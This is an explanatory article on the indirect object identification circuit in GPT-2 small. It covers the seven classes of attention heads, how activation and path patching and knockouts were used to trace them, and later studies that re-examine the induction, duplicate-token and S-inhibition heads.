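# Attention head classes and information flow in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit

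## The task, the model and the seven classes of heads

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a sentence-completion task that researchers use to study how language models work internally. The prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the other name, "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, gets this right almost every time.

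*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. It traces the behavior to 26 of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and sorts them into seven classes by function. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, some carry that information to the end of the sentence, and some copy a name to the output. Together, the 26 heads form a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for one particular behavior. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability, and it tries to recover an algorithm that a person can follow from the internal computation of a trained network.

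Four years on, the circuit is still a common test case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used it to check whether an AI agent can work out the roles of heads by running its own experiments. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes as well as its right answers, and found that it reproduces few of the mistakes.

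### The prompts and the score

Five positions in the prompt come up again and again, and they have short names. IO is the indirect object's name. S1 and S2 are the first and second mention of the subject, the person who does the giving. S1+1 is whatever token follows the first mention, and END is the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. (A token is the unit of text that the model reads, here always a whole word or a punctuation mark.)

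In ABBA prompts, the indirect object comes before the subject at the start of the sentence, so the names in the completed sentence are Mary, John, John, Mary. In BABA prompts, the subject comes first, so the order is John, Mary, John, Mary.

| Type | Prompt | IO | S1 | S1+1 | S2 | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | first "John" | went | second "John" | to |
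| BABA | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | first "John" | and | second "John" | to |

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in both orders. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names and the places and objects from a short list of common words, all one token long so that positions line up from one prompt to the next. The templates are fairly similar. In most, one person gives something to another, and a couple end with "said to" after an argument.

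A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Performance on IOI is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the IO name minus the logit of the S name. A positive difference means that IO, the correct name, has the higher probability. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the difference was positive in 99.3% of cases. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes IO about 35 times as likely as S.

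The mean probability of the IO name was only 49%, though, and most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference compares only the two names, so an account of what drives it can leave unexplained why the model predicts a name at that point at all.

### How a head moves information

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) lists it with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which makes 144 heads. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, counting both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

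At each token position the model keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the token's position in the text. Every layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at END into logits for the next word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one component writes into it stays there for all later components unless one of them deletes it. A head in layer 3 can therefore directly affect a head in layer 7.

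Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions, so they are the obvious components to study in a task like IOI, where the model must predict the answer at "to" and the names appear several words earlier.

A head's computation splits into where it reads from and what it carries over. For a position $i$, the weight that the head puts on an earlier position $j$ (or on $i$ itself) is

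$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

where $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a query, $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a key, and a close match between query and key gives a high score. The softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The product $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit, and it settles where the head attends. What the head then writes at position $i$ is

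$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Here $W_V$ extracts a value vector from each position and $W_O$ maps it back into the residual stream. Their product, $W_{OV}$, is the OV circuit. It settles what the head writes when it attends to a given token, whatever the reason for attending there. (Both formulas leave out a constant scaling factor and the normalization step before each layer.)

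Each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can therefore easily use different subspaces and not interact. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. Query composition changes the later head's query, and key composition changes which positions match it. Value composition changes the information the later head reads from the position it attends to, without changing the attention pattern.

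All three occur in the IOI circuit. In value composition, one head moves information from S1 to S2 and a later head moves it from S2 to END, so together they behave like a single head that moves it from S1 to END.

### Patching, direct effect and knockout

Most of the evidence about the circuit comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the logit difference.

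Patching means running the model on one prompt, saving a component's activation (its output), and pasting that activation into a run on another prompt. If the logit difference changes, the component carries information that matters for the task and differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch detects only what differs between the prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can test. Replacing Mary and John with Alice and Bob throughout changes the names but not their positions, while swapping Mary and John in the opening clause changes their positions but keeps John as the giver. Much of the argument about what the S-inhibition heads write relies on pairs of prompts like these.

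Ordinary patching changes everything downstream, including other heads that read the patched output. Wang and colleagues devised a variant called path patching to isolate a head's direct effect. They give one head its activation from another prompt and hold all other heads at their original values, so the change can travel only through the residual stream and the MLPs. They record what reaches a chosen receiver, which may be the final logits or the queries, keys or values of certain later heads. Then they run the model again, changing only that receiver's input to the recorded one, and measure the change in the logit difference. They used this method to work backwards through the model, from the heads that act on the logits to the heads that act on those heads, and so on down to the early layers.

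A knockout removes a head's contribution. Setting the head's output to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They instead replace the output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives an example in which Alice and Bob go to the store and a third person, Charlie, hands over the milk. The grammar matches that of the IOI prompts, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would be unsuitable because it would still carry the information that some name occurs twice.

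Running the circuit alone means knocking out every head outside it. This lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of it. That figure depends on how the other heads are knocked out. On a related score, where the full model gets 1, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.956 for the same 26 heads when they replaced the other heads' activations with averages, and 0.644 when they replaced them with activations from individual three-name prompts.

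The MLPs stay active throughout. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any single MLP does little harm, except in the first layer, where it reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out all the later MLPs together brings the logit difference to −1.1. So the task depends on something the MLPs do that the circuit does not describe.

### The algorithm and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues propose that the circuit carries out a procedure in three steps:

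1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The procedure uses no grammar and never establishes who gives and who receives. It also cannot choose between the names when both occur twice, and GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes on such sentences.

Attention in the model reaches only backwards, which limits how it could carry out such a procedure. The vectors at "Mary" and at the first "John" can contain nothing about later words, including whether either name will be repeated. The repetition first becomes detectable at S2, but the model has to give its answer at END, so one component has to detect the repetition and another has to bring the result to END. The head that finally picks a name must receive this information through its query, since the keys at the two names can't reflect a later repetition.

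The classes fit this layout closely:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | that this token has occurred before, and where | S-inhibition heads (values; keys for 0.10) |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | which token stands one place back | Induction heads (keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | that this token has occurred before, and where | S-inhibition heads (values for 5.5 and 6.9; keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
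| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | which name repeats, and where it first stood | Name mover heads (queries) |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | the name at the position it attends to | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | the reverse of that name, which lowers its logit | Logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head | in most cases the name at the position it attends to | Logits, mainly after a knockout of the name movers |

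The numbering follows the order of computation. A head can read only what an earlier layer has written, and each head in the table that reads from other heads is in a later layer than they are. The position matters as much as the head, because each head belongs to the circuit at only one token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, according to Wang and colleagues.

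Class membership is not always clear-cut. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurred attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes. The eight backup heads are those that did not already belong to another class and had an effect size above 2% after the name movers were knocked out. Wang and colleagues describe that choice as arbitrary.

The total number of heads also varies between publications. The full paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, lists 26 heads, but the abstract on its ICLR 2023 page and Wang and colleagues' abstract for a NeurIPS 2022 workshop both give 28 heads in seven classes. Haklay and colleagues work with 18 heads in six groups, which matches the full paper's list without the backup heads.

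### The example sentence, step by step

Take the ABBA sentence again: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

The first relevant event happens at "went", where heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one token back, to "John", and write into the residual stream that the previous token was "John". Both heads also attend to the previous token in meaningless strings, so this behavior isn't specific to names or giving.

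The model detects the repetition at the second "John" by two routes. The duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John" and write that this token has occurred before, along with some indication of where. The induction heads in layers 5 and 6 detect the repetition indirectly. Their query at the second "John" matches keys at positions right after an earlier "John", and the key at "went" matches because of what the previous token heads wrote there.

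Elhage and colleagues had earlier found induction heads in much smaller models. These heads normally help continue repeated text. If "John went" has appeared once, they make "went" more likely after the next "John". The IOI circuit instead uses their output for its location information, which points back to the first mention of the name, much like the output of the duplicate token heads.

All this information is at the second "John", four tokens before the final "to", where the model needs it. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, active at "to", attend to the second "John" and move the information across. They write a token signal, which indicates which name repeats, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first appeared, regardless of what the name is. Neither signal identifies "Mary", so the circuit arrives at that name by avoiding "John".

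The name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 are also active at "to", where they attend to earlier names. The S-inhibition signal in their queries considerably reduces their attention to the first "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary". Their OV circuits copy whatever name they attend to, which moves the residual stream at "to" in the direction of "Mary" and raises its logit.

The negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so the model gives the right answer a lower probability than it would with the name movers alone. The backup heads contribute little in an ordinary run. But if a researcher knocks out all three name movers, several backup heads write "Mary" much more strongly, and the logit difference falls by only about 5%.

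## How the repeated name is detected: duplicate token, previous token and induction heads

Information about the repetition reaches the second "John" (S2) by two routes. The duplicate token heads carry it directly from the first "John" (S1), and the previous token and induction heads carry it by way of the word after S1. Wang and colleagues traced both routes but left parts of each mechanism unchecked.

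### The direct route

To find an earlier copy of the current token, a head needs a QK circuit that scores matching pairs of tokens above pairs that don't match. This is easiest to write down for the heads in layer 0, which read the stream before any other component has written to it. If we leave out position, the score between "John" at S2 and some earlier token $t$ is

$$s(\text{John}, t) = e_{\text{John}}^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, e_t$$

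where $e_t$ is the vector for token $t$. In a duplicate token head, this score should be highest when $t$ is also "John", and the same should hold for any other token in its place. Wang and colleagues call a matrix that behaves like this a collision detector.

A duplicate token head also has to write something useful once it attends to S1. Copying the token's identity would add little, because S2 already holds "John". S2 lacks the location of the earlier mention, so Wang and colleagues hypothesize that duplicate token heads copy the position of S1 to S2. This would require an OV circuit that passes on the positional part of what it reads. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 can read the position vectors directly, while head 3.0 reads a residual stream to which three layers have already added their output.

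### The route through the next word

An induction head can't match "John" at S2 with "went" at S1+1 from the tokens alone, since they are different words. Another head first has to mark "went" as the word that follows "John". In the example sentence the steps are:

1. At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one position back and write an encoding of "John" into the residual stream. The stream at "went" now contains "went" plus a trace of "John".
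2. At the second "John", an induction head in layer 5 or 6 forms a query from the token "John".
3. The same head computes a key for every earlier position. The key at "went" reflects the trace of "John", so it matches the query, and the head attends to "went".
4. The head's OV circuit takes information from the stream at "went" and writes it at the second "John".

The third step is key composition. If the previous token head puts all its attention on S1, its contribution to the induction head's score is

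$$x_{S2}^{\top}\; W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; x_{S1}$$

In this term, read from right to left, the previous token head's OV circuit encodes the first "John", and the induction head's QK circuit compares the result with the second "John". The term does not include "went", so the match should work whatever word follows the first "John". In the BABA version that word is "and", and the induction heads attend to it instead.

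*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a blog post, mentions pointer arithmetic as another way to build an induction head in models with position vectors. An earlier head could find S1 and pass its position into the induction head's query, and the induction head could then attend to the next position. If GPT-2 small did this, the duplicate token heads might feed the induction heads, and the two routes would be one. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence the induction heads' queries at S2 and found no significant effect, so their results support two parallel routes.

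### A pointer instead of a prediction

Induction heads usually continue repeated text, which doesn't help with this task. They would predict "went" after the second "John", where the next word is "gave". In the BABA sentence they would favor "and", which is also wrong. Neither word would help at END, where the model has to predict a name.

The IOI score measures only the prediction at END, so an output that favors "went" four tokens earlier does not lower it. The S-inhibition heads use whatever information that output contains about the location of S1. Wang and colleagues describe this as communication by pointers, in which heads pass on the location of information instead of copying the information itself.

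Attending to "went" is not enough to put the location of "John" into the output. The OV circuit must also extract something from the residual stream at "went" that depends on that location, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how it does so. What the pointer encodes, for example a distance or an order among the names, is a separate question.

### Tracing the connections

Wang and colleagues found the evidence for both routes by working backwards from the S-inhibition heads, which attend to S2. To identify which earlier heads supply the information read there, they path-patched each earlier head at S2 into the S-inhibition heads' values, using prompts with three different names and so no repetition to detect.

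The four heads that mattered fall into two classes, distinguished by where they attend from S2. The duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend to S1, while the induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to S1+1, the token after S1.

The same experiment on the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which therefore affect how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three amplify the signal that the other four write. Oddly, 0.1 and 3.0 also affect the keys, but in the opposite direction, so they hinder the model through the keys while helping it through the values. Patching the S-inhibition heads' queries had no significant effect.

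The next experiment tested whether heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went" by induction. If they do, they should depend on heads that write information about the previous token at that position. Patching into the induction heads' keys at S1+1 identified two heads, 4.11 and 2.2, and both attend mainly to the previous token. Patching could easily have identified heads with some other attention pattern, so this result is better evidence for induction than the attention of 5.5 and 6.9 alone.

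### Removing a class at a time

Path patching shows that a connection matters, but knockouts give a better idea of how much the circuit depends on a whole class. Running alone, the full circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10. Wang and colleagues removed further heads from this circuit and report these values:

| Class | Whole class removed | One head of the class kept |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 | 1.90 with 0.1; 1.66 with 0.10; 1.05 with 3.0 |
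| Induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 | 2.12 with 5.5; 1.46 with 6.9 |
| Previous token (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 | 2.28 with 4.11; 1.75 with 2.2 |

Neither route can fully make up for the loss of the other. The full circuit has a logit difference of 3.10. Without the duplicate token heads, this falls by 2.50, to about a fifth of its original value, even though the induction heads are still active. Without the induction heads, it falls by 2.13, to less than a third. The two losses add up to more than 3.10, so the routes' contributions aren't simply additive, and each route seems to contribute more when the other is working.

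Removing the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, does less damage than removing the induction heads. The gap is modest (1.31 against 0.97), but it suggests that the induction heads keep some useful signal without the previous token heads. If the induction heads contributed only through matches that 2.2 and 4.11 make possible, one might expect the two losses to be about the same.

Such figures might be misleading because the isolated circuit lacks heads that could compensate in the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed each class from the full model and got logit differences close to those of the circuit. This suggests that other heads do not compensate when a whole class of detectors is missing.

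Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09. Each of the four sets they list contains at least one previous token head and at least one induction head, so the description of the induction route may be incomplete. But the sets also include heads from other classes, so they don't show what is missing.

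### The same heads on random tokens

Attention patterns in 15 similar sentence templates could be specific to those sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Such a sequence has no grammar and no name to track, so a head can respond to almost nothing except repetition and position.

Three scores measure each head's attention on a sequence of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. The previous token score is the average attention from each token to the one just before it. The duplicate token score is the average attention from each token in the second half to its first occurrence, 100 places back. The induction score is the average attention from each token in the second half to the token after its first occurrence, 99 places back.

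Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous token scores of all 144 heads. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 had two of the top three duplicate token scores, and heads 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the top five induction scores. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were also among the 20 heads that most increased the logit of the correct next token, so they copy tokens as well as matching them.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the tests with 128 such sequences, drawn from the more common tokens. The table sets their scores beside the connections that Wang and colleagues found on IOI prompts:

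| Head | Connection on IOI prompts | Test | Score | Rank among all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | S-inhibition values | duplicate | 0.133 | 3 |
| 3.0 | S-inhibition values | duplicate | 0.660 | 2 |
| 0.10 | S-inhibition keys | duplicate | not listed | below 10 |
| 0.5 | none found | duplicate | 0.703 | 1 |
| 4.11 | induction keys | previous token | 0.988 | 1 |
| 2.2 | induction keys | previous token | 0.485 | 4 |
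| 5.5 | S-inhibition values | induction | 0.927 | 2 |
| 6.9 | S-inhibition values | induction | 0.925 | 3 |
| 5.8, 5.9 | S-inhibition keys | induction | not listed | below 10 |
| 5.1 | none found | induction | 0.936 | 1 |

The rerun confirms the general behavior of 3.0, 4.11, 5.5 and 6.9. It also shows that a high score does not mean a head is in the circuit. Head 5.1 has the highest induction score and is in layer 5, early enough to feed every S-inhibition head, but the patching experiments did not identify it as part of the circuit. Heads 7.2 and 7.10 also score above 0.8 but are not in the circuit.

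*Some common confusion about induction heads* explains why to expect such mismatches. Researchers use "induction head" to mean either the second head in the two-head mechanism described above, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in a two-layer model, or any head that scores well for matching and copying on repeated random tokens. The first sense is mechanistic and the second is behavioral. The post argues that a high score reveals little about a head's role in ordinary text, because random tokens remove nearly every other useful pattern and a head with a more complicated function may fall back on induction. For instance, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 score in the top 10% for both matching and copying.

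According to the post, the simple mechanism leaves out many paths that the heads use, even in the two-layer model. Some induction heads match more than one token, so they respond more strongly when the preceding words also match. This would not help in the example sentence, because "and" precedes the first "John" and a comma precedes the second. The evidence that 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the mechanistic sense comes from the key patching at S1+1. The random-token scores show only that the same heads also behave like induction heads on random tokens.

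### Fuzzy heads and a rival candidate

The three "fuzzy" heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, are the ones that act through the keys of the S-inhibition heads, and they also do badly on random tokens.

Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also gives noticeable weight to the tokens in between. On ordinary web text, it attends strongly to the current token. When that token is a name that has occurred before, the head also attends to the earlier occurrence. It detects duplicates only at short range.

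Distance probably explains much of its failure on the random-token test. *Positional kernels of attention heads* separates a head's preference for certain positions from its preference for certain content. A first-layer head's positional kernel is the attention pattern it would have if every token in the text were the same. The kernels of heads 0.1 and 0.10 decay slowly with distance, so both attend more to nearby duplicates. Head 0.5's kernel is almost flat, so it finds duplicates about equally well anywhere in the text.

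In the example sentence, S1 is six tokens before S2 in the ABBA version and eight in the BABA version. In the random-token test, the earlier copy is 100 tokens back. The test therefore favors head 0.5 over the two heads that work at short range, so a low score on it is weak evidence against a role in IOI.

Other measurements by Yamagiwa and colleagues fit this explanation. Averaged over both halves of the sequence, the share of attention that goes to the current token is 0.918 for head 0.1 and 0.639 for head 0.5. The first half usually contains no duplicate. Even if head 0.1 attended only to the current token there, its share in the second half would have to be about 0.84 to produce that average. The numbers for head 0.5 are what one would expect from a head that attends to the current token until a duplicate appears and then moves most of its attention to the duplicate.

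Yamagiwa and colleagues nevertheless replace 0.10 with 0.5 in the duplicate token class because of the random-token score. They note that the scores Wang and colleagues published already showed a high value for 0.5 and a low one for 0.10. The change suits their purpose, because they wanted labels for general types of head to test a way of comparing weights, but it is not evidence that 0.5 takes part in IOI. Keeping 0.10 as the circuit's only duplicate token head gives a logit difference of 1.66, compared with 1.05 for 3.0, even though 3.0 easily passes the random-token test. The case for including 0.10 in the circuit is therefore stronger, although 0.5 is a better example of a head that detects duplicates in general. *Positional kernels of attention heads* similarly suggests that 0.1 and 0.10 serve short-range grammatical tasks, while 0.5 finds repeated tokens far back, perhaps for later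 induction heads.

The evidence that 5.8 and 5.9 are induction heads is weaker. Apart from the first token of the text, 5.8 attends most to S1+1, but it gives that position less than 10% of its attention. Head 5.9 attends to S1+1 and also to tokens before S1. Yamagiwa and colleagues exclude both from their induction class and add 5.0, 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10.

With the two negative name movers removed, the circuit's logit difference is 4.07. Also removing head 5.9 lowers it to 3.33, while removing 5.8 instead lowers it to 3.83. Removing 5.5 has a larger effect, although the comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues tested the heads with different sets of other heads removed. The results support keeping 5.8 and 5.9 in the circuit as heads that help the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. It is unclear whether they do this by induction, and the "induction head" label is based mostly on where some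 of their attention goes.

### What the weights add

All the tests so far measure activations on particular inputs. Wang and colleagues also list several checks on the weights that they did not have time to run. For the duplicate token heads, they would have tested whether the QK circuit acts as a collision detector and whether the OV circuit copies position vectors. For the induction heads, they would have checked the weight matrices for copying and key composition, as Elhage and colleagues had done in smaller models.

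Two later studies address part of the last point. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Zhe Wang, not the first author of the IOI paper), compares every pair of components in GPT-2 small in which one could write to the other. The measure is a coupling coefficient

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier component writes and $R$ the matrix through which the later one reads. The bars with subscript $F$ denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For key composition, $W$ is the earlier head's OV circuit and $R$ is the later head's QK circuit. The coefficient is high when the directions in which the first head writes most strongly are also those to which the second is most sensitive. For randomly oriented matrices, the average of $C^2$ is one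 divided by the width of the residual stream, here 1/768.

Head 4.11 had the strongest key composition with each of the five induction heads tested (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10), which were those with the highest scores on random tokens. Only 5.5 and 6.9 belong to the IOI circuit, so the result supports the connection from 4.11 to the circuit's two clear induction heads but gives no evidence about 5.8 and 5.9, which were not tested.

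Yamagiwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a measure that ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. Their projection kernel compares the 64-dimensional subspace to which one head writes with the one from which another reads:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces, found by pairing their directions from the best aligned to the worst. The kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they coincide. It is high between the output of 4.11 and the keys of induction heads, but also between that output and the keys of many other heads, so 4.11 seems to write in directions that much of the model can read.

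A strong coupling shows that a connection is possible, but not how much the model uses it. Wang's map includes a test of this. The model was given 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the test measured how much better it predicted the copy than the original. Fixing the output of all five induction heads at its average removed 60.8% of this improvement. Fixing only the output of 4.11 removed 1.9%, even though 4.11 writes more strongly into each of the five than any other head does.

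In the IOI circuit, by contrast, removing 4.11 alone cuts the logit difference from about 3.10 to 1.75. The two experiments use different measures, and the isolated circuit has only one other previous token head, whereas the full model has several. Ordinary induction can probably get the same information from elsewhere. The 1.9% is therefore no reason to doubt the role of 4.11 in IOI, but it does show that ranking first in a map of the weights is weak evidence of a head's importance for a given task.

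The step from the detectors to the S-inhibition heads is harder to see in the weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found no link from the duplicate token or induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' keys among the 30 highest projection kernel values for each type of connection. The projection kernel measures overlap between whole subspaces, so it can easily miss a connection that uses only a few directions, as the connections from heads 3.0 and 5.5 to S-inhibition head 8.6 appear to do.

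## How S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name

The duplicate token and induction heads write their output at the second "John" (S2). The four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, move this information to the final "to" (END), where it changes the name mover heads' queries.

### From S2 to the queries

Wang and colleagues measured an average attention of 0.51 from END to S2 over the four heads, so S2 gets about half of their attention and the rest of the prompt shares the other half. If $r$ is what the earlier heads added to the residual stream at S2, an S-inhibition head turns it into

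$$h = A_{\text{END},\,S2}\; W_{OV}^{\text{inh}}\; r$$

and adds this vector to the stream at END. This is value composition. The S-inhibition heads don't attend to S1 themselves, so any information they carry about S1 has to come from $r$.

The next step is query composition. A name mover in layer 9 or 10 computes its query from the residual stream at END, which now includes $h$. If we ignore normalization, $h$ changes the name mover's score for position $j$ by

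$$\Delta s_j = h^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{mover}}\, x_j$$

This change favors "Mary" only if it is lower at S1 than at IO. Both the token signal and the position signal in $h$ can make it lower at S1.

### What a lower score does

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a name mover at END starts with a score of 2 for each of the two names in the opening clause, and all other tokens together count as one token with a score of 1. The S-inhibition heads then lower the score of S1 by 2 and leave the other scores unchanged.

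| Position | Score before | Attention before | Score after | Attention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO ("Mary") | 2 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.67 |
| S1 ("John") | 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.09 |
| All other tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.24 |

The score of "Mary" doesn't change, but its attention weight rises by more than half because softmax weights add up to one. The ratio of the two names' weights, $e^{s_{IO} - s_{S1}}$, rises from 1 to about 7.4.

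A name mover head copies each name in proportion to the attention it pays to that name. With equal attention, it raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by about the same amount and adds almost nothing to the logit difference. Once the S-inhibition heads have shifted its attention to 0.67 on "Mary" and 0.09 on "John", its contribution to the logit difference is proportional to 0.67 − 0.09 = 0.58. The S-inhibition heads lower the logit of "John" only by reducing the name movers' attention to "John", which makes them copy less of it.

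Measurements in GPT-2 small mostly support the view that S-inhibition heads affect the output indirectly. When Wang and colleagues path-patched each head's direct path to the logits, only name movers and negative name movers had large effects. But after they knocked out the three name movers, S-inhibition heads were among the heads that directly raised the logit difference. So S-inhibition heads may have some direct influence on the output, at least when the name movers are knocked out.

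### Patching and removing the four heads

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by path-patching each earlier head into the name movers' queries. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO, which gave the class its name.

The keys at both names stayed the same, so the shift in attention must come from the queries.

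Removing the heads shows how much the circuit depends on them:

| S-inhibition heads left in the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All four | about 3.10 |
| Only 8.10 | 1.01 |
| Only 7.9 | 0.92 |
| Only 8.6 | 0.86 |
| Only 7.3 | 0.43 |
| None | 0.24 |

With a logit difference of 0.24, "Mary" is only about 1.3 times as likely as "John", compared with about 22 times in the intact circuit. One would expect this if the name movers still copy names but receive almost no information about which one to avoid. Removing any one class of detectors causes a smaller loss, which makes sense because both detection routes run through the S-inhibition heads.

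No single S-inhibition head can replace the whole class. Adding back the most effective one, 8.10, recovers 0.77 of the 2.86 that the circuit loses without all four. The four individual gains add up to 2.26, so the heads' combined effect is somewhat larger than the sum of their separate effects. As with the detectors, removing the whole class from the full model gives a result close to that of removing it from the circuit.

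### How many heads redirect the answer

Removal shows that the model needs the S-inhibition heads, but it doesn't show that their output is enough to determine the answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* describes a test of this second point. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name, such as:

- **Base prompt:** When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
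- **Donor prompt:** When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The experiment runs the model on the base prompt but replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads at END with their outputs on the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then gives the donor's answer, "John", a higher probability than "Mary". The swap doesn't change earlier positions, so the second name in the residual stream at S2 is still "John".

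The researchers first picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, which include all four S-inhibition heads, two of the three name movers and five backup name movers. They then tested every subset of the 14 (16,384 sets) on 2,048 pairs of prompts. To make sure they had not missed a smaller solution by limiting the search to these heads, they also tested every single head and every pair among all 144 heads.

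The smallest set with a success rate above 0.9 is heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. All three are S-inhibition heads, and no other set of three among the 14 candidates reached the threshold. Head 7.3, the only S-inhibition head not in the set, also restored the least in the removal experiment.

The set contains no name movers, although they write the answer. Swapping an S-inhibition head changes the input to all the name movers and backup heads, whereas swapping one name mover changes only its own output, and the other heads still promote "Mary". This probably explains why a few heads in layers 7 and 8 control the answer better than an equal number of heads closer to the output.

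Even so, control is spread over several heads. No single head had a success rate above 0.073, and no pair exceeded 0.466. The minimum of three heads also depends on the threshold of 0.9, which the successful set barely passed at 0.905. At a threshold of 0.95, the minimum rises to four of the 14 candidates.

The same test on five other models gave smaller sets. These models have the same architecture as GPT-2 small and differ from one another only in their random seed:

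| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models solve the task almost equally well, with accuracies from 98.9% to 99.8%. Each of the five seed models needs two heads, one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. They might be a relay head and a head that copies names, but the swaps don't test what either head does. Matching labels don't help identify them either, since head 8.6 in one model has no particular relation to head 8.6 in another.

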